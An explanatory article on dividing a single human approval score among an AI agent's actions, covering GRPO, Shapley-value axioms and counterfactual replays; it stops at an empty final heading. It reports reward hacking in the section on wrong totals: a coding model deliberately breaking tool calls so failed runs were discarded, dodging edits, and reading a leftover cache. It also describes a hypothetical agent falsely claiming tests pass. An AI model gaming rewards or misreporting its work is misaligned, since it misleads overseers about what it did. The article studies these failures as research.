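# Dividing Human Approval Among an Agent's Actions: Fairness Axioms, Shapley Values and Reward Hacking

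## From one approval score to a training signal

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit or blame for a result known only at the end of a task. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Language-model agents have made it more pressing, because they work through long tasks alone and people tend to judge only the finished product.

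Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent opens a dozen files, runs the test suite, misreads an error message, tries a fix that does nothing, finds the real bug, corrects it and writes a short summary. The programmer reviews the result and gives it 8 out of 10. Training then has to make some of those actions more likely and others less likely, using only that score.

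A *run* (called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in much of the literature) is the full sequence of actions an agent takes on one task, along with what it observes between them. An *action* here usually means one turn, which is all the text, such as a command or a search query, that the model writes before its environment responds. A turn consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and some methods treat each token as a separate action. The agent's *policy* is the rule it acts by. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human judgements, defines it as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For these agents, the policy is the language model. *Approval* is the single score for a whole run. People rarely have time to score every run, so developers collect human judgements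 and use them to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the approval a run would get.

Approval can come from how users respond to an agent's work, without a rating form. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model partly on such responses from customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this feedback now arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect it to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but also "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. Each judgement would then have to be divided among more actions.

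### The weight in the policy gradient

Most methods for training on such a score belong to one family, policy gradients. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, typically billions of adjustable numbers, and each update shifts them like this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ of a run with $T$ actions, $s_t$ is everything the agent had seen by then, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that action under the policy. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that raises the action's log-probability fastest. The weight $w_t$ is a number whose size sets how strongly the update changes the action's probability. The update makes the action more likely if $w_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

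The weights are the only part of the formula that depends on how good each action was, so choosing them means deciding how to divide the approval among the actions, even if unintentionally. Lambert lists six standard choices, among them the reward of the whole run, the reward that arrives after the action, and the *advantage*, which is the approval the agent can expect after taking the action minus what it could expect on average from the same point. Most recipes built on human feedback also subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, though many teams that train on checkable answers now leave it out.

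The weights do not have to add up to the approval. Subtracting from $w_t$ any number that depends on the situation but not on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the possible actions at that point sum to one. Practitioners subtract such a number to reduce noise, so most of their weights are differences from some average.

### Paying the last action, or paying every action the same

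The crudest division gives the whole score to the last action. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, notes that reward models normally do something similar, scoring only the last token of a response. If developers used those scores directly as weights, the coding agent's summary would get all 8 points and finding the bug would get none. In practice, they give earlier actions some of the credit. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the early ChatGPT models, trains a second network to predict at every point how much reward is still to come, and gives a positive weight to an action that raises the forecast. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one is scored.

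A method that needs less computation is to weight each action by all the reward that comes after it. Because the only reward comes at the end, this total is the same at every step. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token gets the same weight when there is a single final reward, no discount for delay and one reference level for the whole run.

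GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is this uniform weighting plus a comparison. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times and a reward model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score $R_i$, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight of every token in that attempt:

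$$w_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Suppose four attempts at the failing test score 8, 6, 4 and 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the weights are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the best attempt, the correct fix, the misread error message and the fix that did nothing all get +1.34. In the worst attempt, all actions get −1.34, even the sensible ones. If all four attempts score the same, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

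GRPO separates good runs from bad ones but makes no distinction inside a run. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment", and *PBSD* (2026) describes the same problem in search agents, whose turns contribute very unequally to the final answer. Mishra and colleagues also measured a side effect. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with groups of two, four and eight attempts, the attempts' contributions to an update spanned only about two effective directions, whatever the group size. Larger groups still sped up learning, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a better estimate of those directions. The problems were single-turn, so the result may not carry over to long agent runs.

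It is easy to overstate the case against uniform weighting. In its plain form it is correct on average. A useless action turns up about as often in good runs as in bad ones, so over enough runs the pushes on it cancel. The difficulty is how many runs count as enough, and here length matters. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives these typical figures:

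| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Household and shopping simulations (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

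In a survey, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for any one action is roughly a hundred times lower in a hundred-turn run with a pass-or-fail reward than in a single-turn problem. This is only a rule of thumb, because Zhang later warns that the noise does not scale with run length by the same factor in every case. As some direct evidence of the problem, Zhang describes a project in which agents trained on a single final reward settled into repeating safe behaviours.

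Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely changes the final reward. If the run scores well, uniform weighting makes the bad call more likely. To address this, Cursor inserted a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model, at that turn only, towards what the model would have written with the hint in view.

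### A wrong total and a wrong split

Reward hacking means raising the measured approval without doing what the approval was meant to reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for network coverage and hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into two overlapping groups, those where the scoring is flawed and those where the scoring is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the task.

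Both of those groups concern the score of the run as a whole, but reward hacking can also arise when a rule divides a correct score among the actions. For dividing approval, the more important distinction is between a *wrong total*, where the score for the whole run is wrong, and a *wrong split*, where the total is right but the rule credits the wrong action.

The training of Cursor's Composer models gives several examples of a wrong total score. The developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. At another point, the model avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making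 fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer 2.5 was trained partly on rebuilding features that an agent had deleted from a codebase, and Cursor reports that the model once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In each case, the run as a whole was treated more favorably than it should have been, and no way of dividing the score among the model's actions would have corrected that.

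Reward models create the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes reward hacking as optimisation that pushes a policy towards responses with high predicted reward but no matching true value. This often produces padded and repetitive answers.

Dividing a wrong approval score accurately among an agent's actions can make the score more harmful. Suppose the coding agent never ran the tests, but its summary claims that they all pass, and the programmer raises the score because of that claim. A rule that accurately traces approval to its causes will assign part of the score to the false claim, and so reward that claim in particular. Uniform weighting would have reinforced the claim no more than any other action in the run.

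*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a wrong split. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a multi-turn form of GRPO. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so the totals were sound. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a non-agentic reference. The model kept using its tools about as often, but a smaller fraction of the calls executed successfully.

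The uniform weight explains this. After a tool call fails, the model tends to try again, so runs that end in a wrong answer contain many tool calls. Every call in such a run gets the same negative weight, including calls that worked before a later reasoning error. The paper proves that, within a group of attempts, the net weight on tool calls is negative exactly when the failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones, which can happen even when most runs succeed. Averaging over tokens gives long runs more influence, which alone turned the net weight from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches. A remedy that raised the average weight on tool calls to at least zero, together with two other measures, improved mean accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points for this model and by 4.61 for a smaller one. The three measures were applied together,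 so the better division of weight may not account for all of the gain.

That experiment shows damage rather than reward hacking, because the model's score fell along with its skill. A wrong split leads to hacking when the agent can exploit it to get more reward. Suppose a rule gives a large share to any action that looks like checking one's work. Training on those shares produces more actions that look like checking, so the shares rise while approval of the finished work stays the same.

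### Why use axioms at all

Zhang counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models in papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Some restart a run from the middle several times and compare the outcomes. Others train a network to predict the outcome, or use another language model to grade each turn. The survey does not rank the methods, because the papers' set-ups differ too much for their results to be compared directly.

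Logs of past runs cannot always determine an action's credit either, as Zhang shows with a small construction. In an everyday version of it, a server is in one of two hidden states with equal probability, the agent retries its request in only one of them, and every run succeeds. The runs with a retry might have failed without it, while a retry would have made no difference in the other runs. In that case, the average effect of retrying is +½. Alternatively, the runs with a retry might have succeeded anyway, while a retry would have made the others fail. The average effect is then −½. The logs are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the logs cannot recover even the sign of the credit.

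Another way to choose a rule is to start with axioms, which state what the rule must never do, such as give credit to an action that made no difference to the approval, or give out more credit in total than the run received. Anyone can test a rule against an axiom on paper before training, and a failed test gives a specific example of the rule going wrong. Each axiom needs a good justification, however, and one that suits partners dividing a profit may be a poor one for training an agent. Axioms also constrain only the split, so they can't correct a wrong total. But a handful of modest-looking axioms together exclude every rule except the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory.

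## The four axioms and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies how people who achieve more together than apart might divide the proceeds. A *game* consists of a set of players $N$ and a function $v$ that gives the amount each subset of players, called a *coalition*, could achieve without the others. In an agent's run, the players are the actions, and the *coalition value* $v(S)$ is the approval the run would get if only the actions in $S$ were present. Estimating these values is a separate problem, so we assume for now that they are known.

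Suppose a coding agent takes three actions. It reads the error log (A), edits the code (B) and writes a closing report (C), and a reviewer gives the run 10 points. The coalition values are:

| Actions present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

If the agent edits without reading the log, it repairs only part of the fault and gets 4 points. Reading the log earns nothing by itself but adds 2 points to the edit's score. The reviewer also gives 2 points for a plausible report when the agent has done no other work.

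The *marginal contribution* of an action to a coalition is the change in value when the action joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The edit's marginal contribution depends on the coalition: it is 4 if no other action is present and 8 if both others are. A rule for dividing the approval must still assign the edit a single amount.

### What each axiom requires

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted to put a number on the prospect of playing a game, so that a player could compare it with other prospects. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he derived that number from three axioms. His efficiency axiom also covered players who make no difference, whom most later accounts cover in a separate fourth axiom. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces his version in its entry *Shapley value*. Below, $\phi_i(v)$ is the share a rule gives to action $i$.

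*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the approval of the whole run:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The last term is the approval of a run with no actions, which is zero in the example. The name "efficiency" comes from economics and doesn't refer to speed. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that it fits loosely even there, since a smaller coalition can sometimes do better than everyone together. If the agent had ended its run by breaking something, the axiom would still require dividing the lower, final score.

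*Symmetry* requires equal shares for interchangeable actions. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Nothing else about the two actions, such as which came earlier or took more effort, may affect their shares.

The *null player* axiom requires a share of zero for any action that never changes the value of a coalition it joins. That is, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. Reading the log is worth nothing alone, but it changes the value of a coalition that contains an edit, so it is not a null player.

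*Linearity* concerns how the rule treats two games with the same players:

$$\phi_i(a v + b w) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$$

Shapley required only the case $a = b = 1$, usually called additivity. Suppose two reviewers score every version of the run and the approval is the sum of their scores. Under linearity, dividing each reviewer's score separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the total.

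This last axiom is the least clearly about fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a standard textbook's remark that it is "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Airiau's lecture slides, *The Shapley Value*, give arguments for and against it. Additivity makes sense if shares are expected payoffs, or if the players are splitting the cost of separate services. But it assumes that the two games do not interact, and people may behave differently in the combined game than in either part. For example, a reviewer may forgive a poor report when the code works, so their approval is not the sum of a score for code and a score for writing.

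### The formula and the six orders

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives each action the *Shapley value*:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions. If the actions join the run one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present when action $i$ arrives. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ sequences, and the remaining actions can arrive after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences, so this happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore an action's marginal contribution averaged over every order of arrival.

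Three actions have six orders:

| Order of joining | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.67** | **5.67** | **2.67** |

Every row adds up to 10, so the averages do too. These orders serve only to compute the averages. Only the first is the order in which the agent acted, and some of the others would make little sense as real sequences of events, such as those that put a report before the edit it describes.

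### Why no other rule fits

The proof breaks the game into very simple ones. For any group of actions $T$, the *unanimity game* $u_T$ has value 1 if all the members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine how to divide this 1. Actions outside $T$ never change the value, so the null player axiom gives them zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 1. Each member must therefore get $1/|T|$, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states in a survey of such rules. The same argument works if the 1 is replaced by any other number, including a negative one.

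Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weights, known as Harsanyi dividends, measure what a group adds beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for:

$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R$$

Starting from single actions and working up to larger groups fixes every weight in turn. In the example, the edit alone has a weight of 4 and the report alone 2. The log and the edit together get 6, of which the edit accounts for 4, so that pair has a weight of 2. The full run gets 10 and its subgroups account for 8, which leaves 2 for all three actions together. All the other weights are zero. Linearity then says to divide each piece separately and add up the shares:

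| Actions that must all be present | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.67** | **5.67** | **2.67** |

Any rule that obeys the axioms must give these totals. The Shapley value obeys all four, which follows quickly from its formula.

Unlike the list of orders, the second table shows that 2 of the report's 2.67 points are approval that a report would get even with no work behind it. Those 2 points are an error in the total, which the axioms cannot correct.

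*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game even when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, each of which keeps only some of the players. This removes much of the concern that uniqueness depends on games that no run could produce. Linearity is not a necessary premise either, since Young (1985) derived the same rule from efficiency, symmetry and a condition on marginal contributions.

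*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of linearity. Any rule loses information when it reduces seven coalition values to three shares, or more than a million values to twenty shares, but a linear rule always ignores the same patterns in $v$, no matter how large they are. Suppose the log, edit and report were worth 1.67, 5.67 and 2.67 points in every coalition, with no interaction. The Shapley shares would be the same as in the example, although the agent could skip the log and lose only 1.67 points instead of 4. Li and colleagues propose nonlinear rules that keep the other axioms. On a measure of how well the shares rank the players, these rules did better in their experiments than variants of the Shapley value that give up only efficiency.

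### Other rules on the same numbers

Several simpler rules each break only one of the four axioms:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 10 | none |
| Equal split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | null player |
| Removing one action at a time | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | efficiency |
| Banzhaf value | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | efficiency |
| Joining in time order | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | symmetry |
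| Equal split among actions that are not null | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | linearity |

The equal split corresponds to uniform weighting in GRPO. It would give 2.5 points to a fourth action that did nothing, taking those points from the other three.

Removing one action at a time gives each action the approval that the run would lose without it. This is the most natural test because each comparison changes only one thing about what happened. The shares add up to 16 because the rule counts joint achievements more than once. The last 2 points need all three actions, so removing any of them loses those points, and the rule credits them three times. The rule gives too little credit when actions can substitute for one another. If any two of the three actions were enough for all 10 points, removing one would lose nothing and every share would be zero.

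Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study a version of this rule for teams of agents. It blames each agent for the improvement the team would see if that agent alone switched to its best policy. They show that the total blame can exceed the most the team could gain. It can also be very small when the agents would have to change together to improve the outcome.

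The *Banzhaf value* is an average of marginal contributions, like the Shapley value, but it gives all coalitions of the other actions the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, as if a coin toss decided whether each other action is present. For the edit, the four marginal contributions are 4, 6, 4 and 8, which average 5.5. The three actions' values in the example add up to half a point too little, because the rule gives out only three quarters of the 2 points that need all three actions. If an achievement needed ten actions, the rule would give out only about 2% of it, since all nine others would rarely be present by chance. The total can also be too high. In the case where any two of three actions suffice for 10 points, each action gets 5, or 15 in all. Triantafyllou and colleagues also find that the rule may over-blame agents.

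Adding actions only in the order they happened uses just the first row of the table of orders. Reading the log gets no credit, because there is no edit yet for it to improve, and the edit gets credit for the whole benefit of having read the log. An agent trained on these shares would have no direct reason to read logs. The rule breaks symmetry most plainly when two actions are both essential, since the later one gets all the credit. The rule measures each action's contribution with later actions absent, so it differs from tracking the approval an agent can expect as a run unfolds, where reading a useful log can raise the forecast at once.

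The last rule in the table comes from Kumar and colleagues, who use it to show how much the Shapley value's uniqueness depends on linearity. It gives nothing to null players and divides the total equally among the rest. Suppose only the edit matters in one game, where it is worth 4, and only the report matters in another, where it is worth 2. The rule gives the edit 4 in the first game and the report 2 in the second. Linearity requires the same amounts when the two games are added together, but the rule gives 3 to each.

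All of these rules except the two equal splits are weighted averages of marginal contributions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that such averages always satisfy linearity and the null player axiom, but need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes a family that keeps efficiency by averaging marginal contributions over the orders of joining, weighted by any chosen probability distribution. Putting all the probability on the order A, B, C gives the time-order shares, and making every order equally likely gives the Shapley value.

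### Fairness among players who can refuse

In the original theory, the players were people or firms who could decline to cooperate, and a coalition's value was what its members could get on their own. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines this value, $v(S)$, as what the coalition can "assuredly win" whatever the others do. In one example, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and two others have a right glove each, competition drives the price of right gloves to zero. But the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. Shapley describes the 17 cents as some credit for bargaining power, since owners of a plentiful good can collude and hold back supply.

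Another standard for a good division is stability. The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Serrano gives an example in which the core is empty, because any two of three players can take the whole prize, so some pair can always do better. The Shapley value still gives each player one third. In the coding example, the Shapley shares lie in the core, since every pair of actions gets at least as much as it could earn alone.

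The Shapley value can also emerge from bargaining. Serrano describes a procedure devised by Hart and Mas-Colell in which chance picks a player to propose a division and the others accept or refuse in turn. In its simplest form, one refusal sends the proposer away with nothing, and the rest start again. Suppose A, B and C were people with the values above:

- If A proposes, B and C could refuse and expect 4 and 2. A has to offer them that much and keeps 4.
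- If B proposes, A and C could refuse and expect 0 and 2. B keeps 8.
- If C proposes, A and B could refuse and expect 1 and 5. C keeps 4.

Each player is equally likely to propose, so A expects $(4+0+1)/3 = 1.67$. The same calculation gives 5.67 for B and 2.67 for C. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) obtains the Shapley value from a different procedure, in which a player can reject the offered prices and form a new coalition with everyone who moves later.

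The story of players arriving in random order is harder to defend as a voluntary arrangement. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks whether players would accept their marginal contribution on arrival if they could let someone else go ahead. In the coding example, A would wait, because A gets nothing for joining first and 4 for joining last. This game is *convex*, meaning that marginal contributions never fall as the coalition grows. Lim proves that in every convex game some player has a reason to wait at some point, unless marginal contributions never change. The problem comes from the timing of the payments, and Lim also shows that a different schedule can reach the same final shares without giving anyone a reason to wait, provided some payments can be negative.

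None of this reasoning carries over directly to actions. An edit can't refuse to take part or threaten to join another run. The 6 points for B and C without A describe a run that did not happen, and the edit and the report can't use them to bargain with the log. Shapley interpreted the value as what a game is worth to a player, which also requires players with preferences. In *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, Roth (1977) showed that this interpretation requires players who are neutral to both ordinary risk and strategic risk, which comes from dealing with other players. Actions have no preferences or attitudes to risk. Suppose a run needs one edit and one test, and the agent runs two equivalent tests. Each test gets about a sixth of the approval, as in the glove market. The glove owners' sixth reflected their power to collude, but tests can't collude, so their share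 needs a different justification.

### What could replace bargaining

Incentives are one possible reason to adopt the axioms, since training responds to the shares by changing the policy that produces the actions. On this view the null player axiom has an obvious purpose, because it means an agent gains nothing from padding its runs with useless steps. The case for symmetry is less clear. The axioms also omit the property most relevant to incentives. A designer would want an agent that replaces an action with a better one to get at least as large a share for it, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the Shapley value does not guarantee this.

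A large share also doesn't prove that more of the same would help. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with output $2-(x-1)^2$. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, and the model's average output over all inputs is zero, so the input gets a Shapley value of 2. Yet raising $x$ further lowers the output. Similarly, the report's 2.67 points are based on comparing it with having no report, so they don't show whether a longer one would earn more.

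Explanation is another candidate, and it has the longest record in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to describe how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms do not suit this purpose well. When a prediction is the product of several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, even if one is much larger than the others. They also cite a study in which many data scientists relied on such shares to decide whether a model was ready for use, without understanding what the numbers meant. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider only efficiency essential, because it ties the shares to the quantity being explained. They treat the choice among efficient rules as a choice of summary. That seems about right for a person reviewing an agent's run. The time-order shares and the Shapley shares both describe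 the example accurately, and the reviewer can use them to answer different questions about it.

The remaining candidate is faster learning. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat pieces of a language model's response as players and use their Shapley values as rewards during training. They cite the axioms to justify calling this division fair and principled, but their goal is to make training converge sooner. The axioms place no conditions on noise or the number of runs an agent needs. A rule could satisfy all four and still slow training down if its shares were hard to estimate, so a claim about speed needs experimental evidence.

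Whatever the purpose, the shares depend on coalition values that the axioms take as given. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that no method of division can correct a badly chosen $v$. Suppose the reviewer in the example would give a report without an edit 0 points instead of 2, whether or not the agent had read the log. The agent's actions and the 10 points for the actual run would stay the same, but the report's Shapley share would fall from 2.67 to 1.67 and the edit's would rise from 5.67 to 6.67. These changes come entirely from the reviewer's hypothetical scores for runs that never took place.

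## What a run is worth when some actions are missing

The reviewer in the example saw only the complete run, so the other seven coalition values have to come from somewhere else. A reward model does not solve this, because it was trained on people's judgements of complete responses.

### Four ways to leave an action out

The *baseline* is whatever replaces an absent action, which may be nothing. The table below shows four ways to divide the same run's 10 points, differing only in how they treat absent actions.

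| What happens when an action is absent | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes without it, and later actions suffer (the original example) | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 10 |
| Its entry disappears and everything else stays as recorded | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| As in the first row, but a one-word report fills in for a missing one | 1.67 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 9 |
| The agent's policy chooses again | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

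Deletion, in the second row, takes the least computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies it to teams of language-model agents by masking one worker agent out of a finished run, leaving the environment and the other agents as they were, and crediting the worker with the drop in reward. The resulting share measures how much the score depends on the deleted part of the record. In the coding example, the corrected code remains after the step of reading the log is deleted, so the edit alone gets 6 points, the edit with the report gets 10, and reading the log becomes a null player.

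That zero is misleading, because the agent found the right line by reading the log. Deleting an action keeps later actions that the agent would not have taken without it. This agent would almost never make the edit without reading the log, so the score for the edit alone is poor evidence of what reading the log was worth.

Replacing missing actions with filler preserves the run's structure. Cao and colleagues, for example, put blank spaces where the missing pieces of text had been. An action's share then measures how much better it was than the particular placeholder used. In the third row, an automatic "Done." replaces a missing report and always earns 1 point. The difference made by the real report therefore shrinks by 1 in every comparison, and the shares add up to 9 because they divide only the improvement over a run made of placeholders.

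Another option is to let the policy redo the missing part. Cao and colleagues call this the ideal, although they used blanks instead. An action's share then measures how much better it was than what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose the agent reads the log nine times out of ten and always goes on to edit and report. If the policy chooses again at the first step, the run scores 10 nine times out of ten and 6 otherwise, or 9.6 on average. Reading the log gets the remaining 0.4 points, and the other two actions get nothing because the agent would have taken them anyway. This makes sense for training, since there is no need to reinforce an action the agent always takes, but it would be a poor explanation for a programmer who wanted to know why the bug went away.

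Redoing part of a run also introduces new randomness. If a test server fails during the second attempt, the original action looks better than it was. A counterfactual replay tries to avoid this by estimating how the run would have gone with the same randomness if the agent had acted differently.

### Replaying a run with the same luck

The idea began as a way to explain single events. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, note that a "why" question is incomplete until it names an alternative. Why an economy grew by 2% has a different answer for someone who expected 5% than for someone comparing it with a country in recession. They draw the alternative from what normally happens. A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, but oxygen is so rarely absent that the lightning should get more of the credit. They then use the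 Shapley formula to divide the total effect among the causes.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply this to the actions of a learning agent. They describe a run with a *structural causal model*, in which fixed equations compute each event from its causes and a random input:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, u^a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u^s_t), \qquad y_t = r(s_t, a_t, u^y_t)$$

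Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action and $y_t$ the reward at step $t$. The $u$ terms contain all the randomness. Their values determine the whole run, so we can change one action while keeping the randomness the same.

To evaluate a coalition, the algorithm starts from the recorded first situation and goes through the run step by step:

1. If the action at this step is one to replace, draw a new action from the baseline policy.
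2. If it is one to keep and the situation matches the record, repeat the recorded action.
3. If it is one to keep but the situation has changed, draw an action from the agent's own policy.
4. If the situation and the action both match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next situation. Otherwise, let a simulator draw new ones.

A replay can leave the recorded path, return to it by chance, and resume using the record. The third rule addresses the problem with deletion because the agent does not have to repeat an action that no longer fits.

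Li, Lee and Bareinboim define a coalition as the set of actions to *replace*, which reverses the convention used so far but gives the same Shapley values. The value of replacing the set $Z$ is $f(Z) = Y - Y_Z$, where $Y$ is the recorded return (the run's total reward) and $Y_Z$ is the return of a replay with the actions in $Z$ replaced. The shares therefore add up to the recorded return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced.

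Replaying a run with the same random outcomes makes an action's effect easier to measure. In a one-step example, a hidden coin flip adds 100 points if it lands heads, and the right action adds 1. Returns from separate attempts have a variance of about 2,500, which makes the action's effect hard to detect. If the replay keeps the same coin result, switching between the right action and a wrong one changes the return by exactly 1 every time.

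After a replay diverges from the original run, it makes new random draws, which assumes that luck in one situation is independent of luck in another. Li, Lee and Bareinboim note that any environment of the kind they study has a causal model with this property, but they list excluding correlated luck as a limitation. Suppose a server outage would have affected the run whatever the agent did. A replay that draws a new server state may credit an action for avoiding an outage that the action had no effect on.

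### Four causal requirements

Li, Lee and Bareinboim set four requirements for causal credit:

- An action that could not have affected the outcome gets zero.
- An action that did affect it gets something other than zero.
- Of two actions with the same effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable gets more credit. This is the rule that favours lightning over oxygen.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more.

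The first follows from the null player axiom, and the proof of the fourth uses the Shapley value's monotonicity in marginal contributions. The proof of the second has a gap. It relies on one nonzero marginal contribution making the whole share nonzero, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, in a run of two actions, an action that adds 2 points on its own and removes 2 points when the other is present gets a share of zero. Lee and colleagues had claimed only that the property holds for their explanations in almost all causal models.

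### Sampling coalitions

Replaying every coalition of a hundred actions is impossible, so the algorithm samples coalitions. Each action's share is a weighted sum of $f(Z)$ over all coalitions, and only the weights differ between actions. A single replay therefore improves the estimates for all $T$ actions. $M$ replays take about $TM$ simulated steps, whereas estimating each action's share separately would take about $T^2M$.

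The choice of coalitions matters too. If a coin toss decided whether to replace each action, nearly every sample would replace about half of them, while the Shapley formula gives large weights to coalitions that replace almost none or almost all. Li, Lee and Bareinboim derive the sampling rule that minimises a bound on the variance. It first picks a size $k$ with probability proportional to $\sqrt{c_k}$, and then picks a coalition of that size at random:

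$$c_k = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{T-k}\right) \text{ for } k < T, \qquad c_T = \frac{1}{T^2}$$

In a run of 100 actions, a sample is about five times as likely to replace one action as to replace fifty. A learned model can also forecast the end of a replay instead of running it, which reduces noise, but the forecast's errors then affect the shares.

### Where the replays helped

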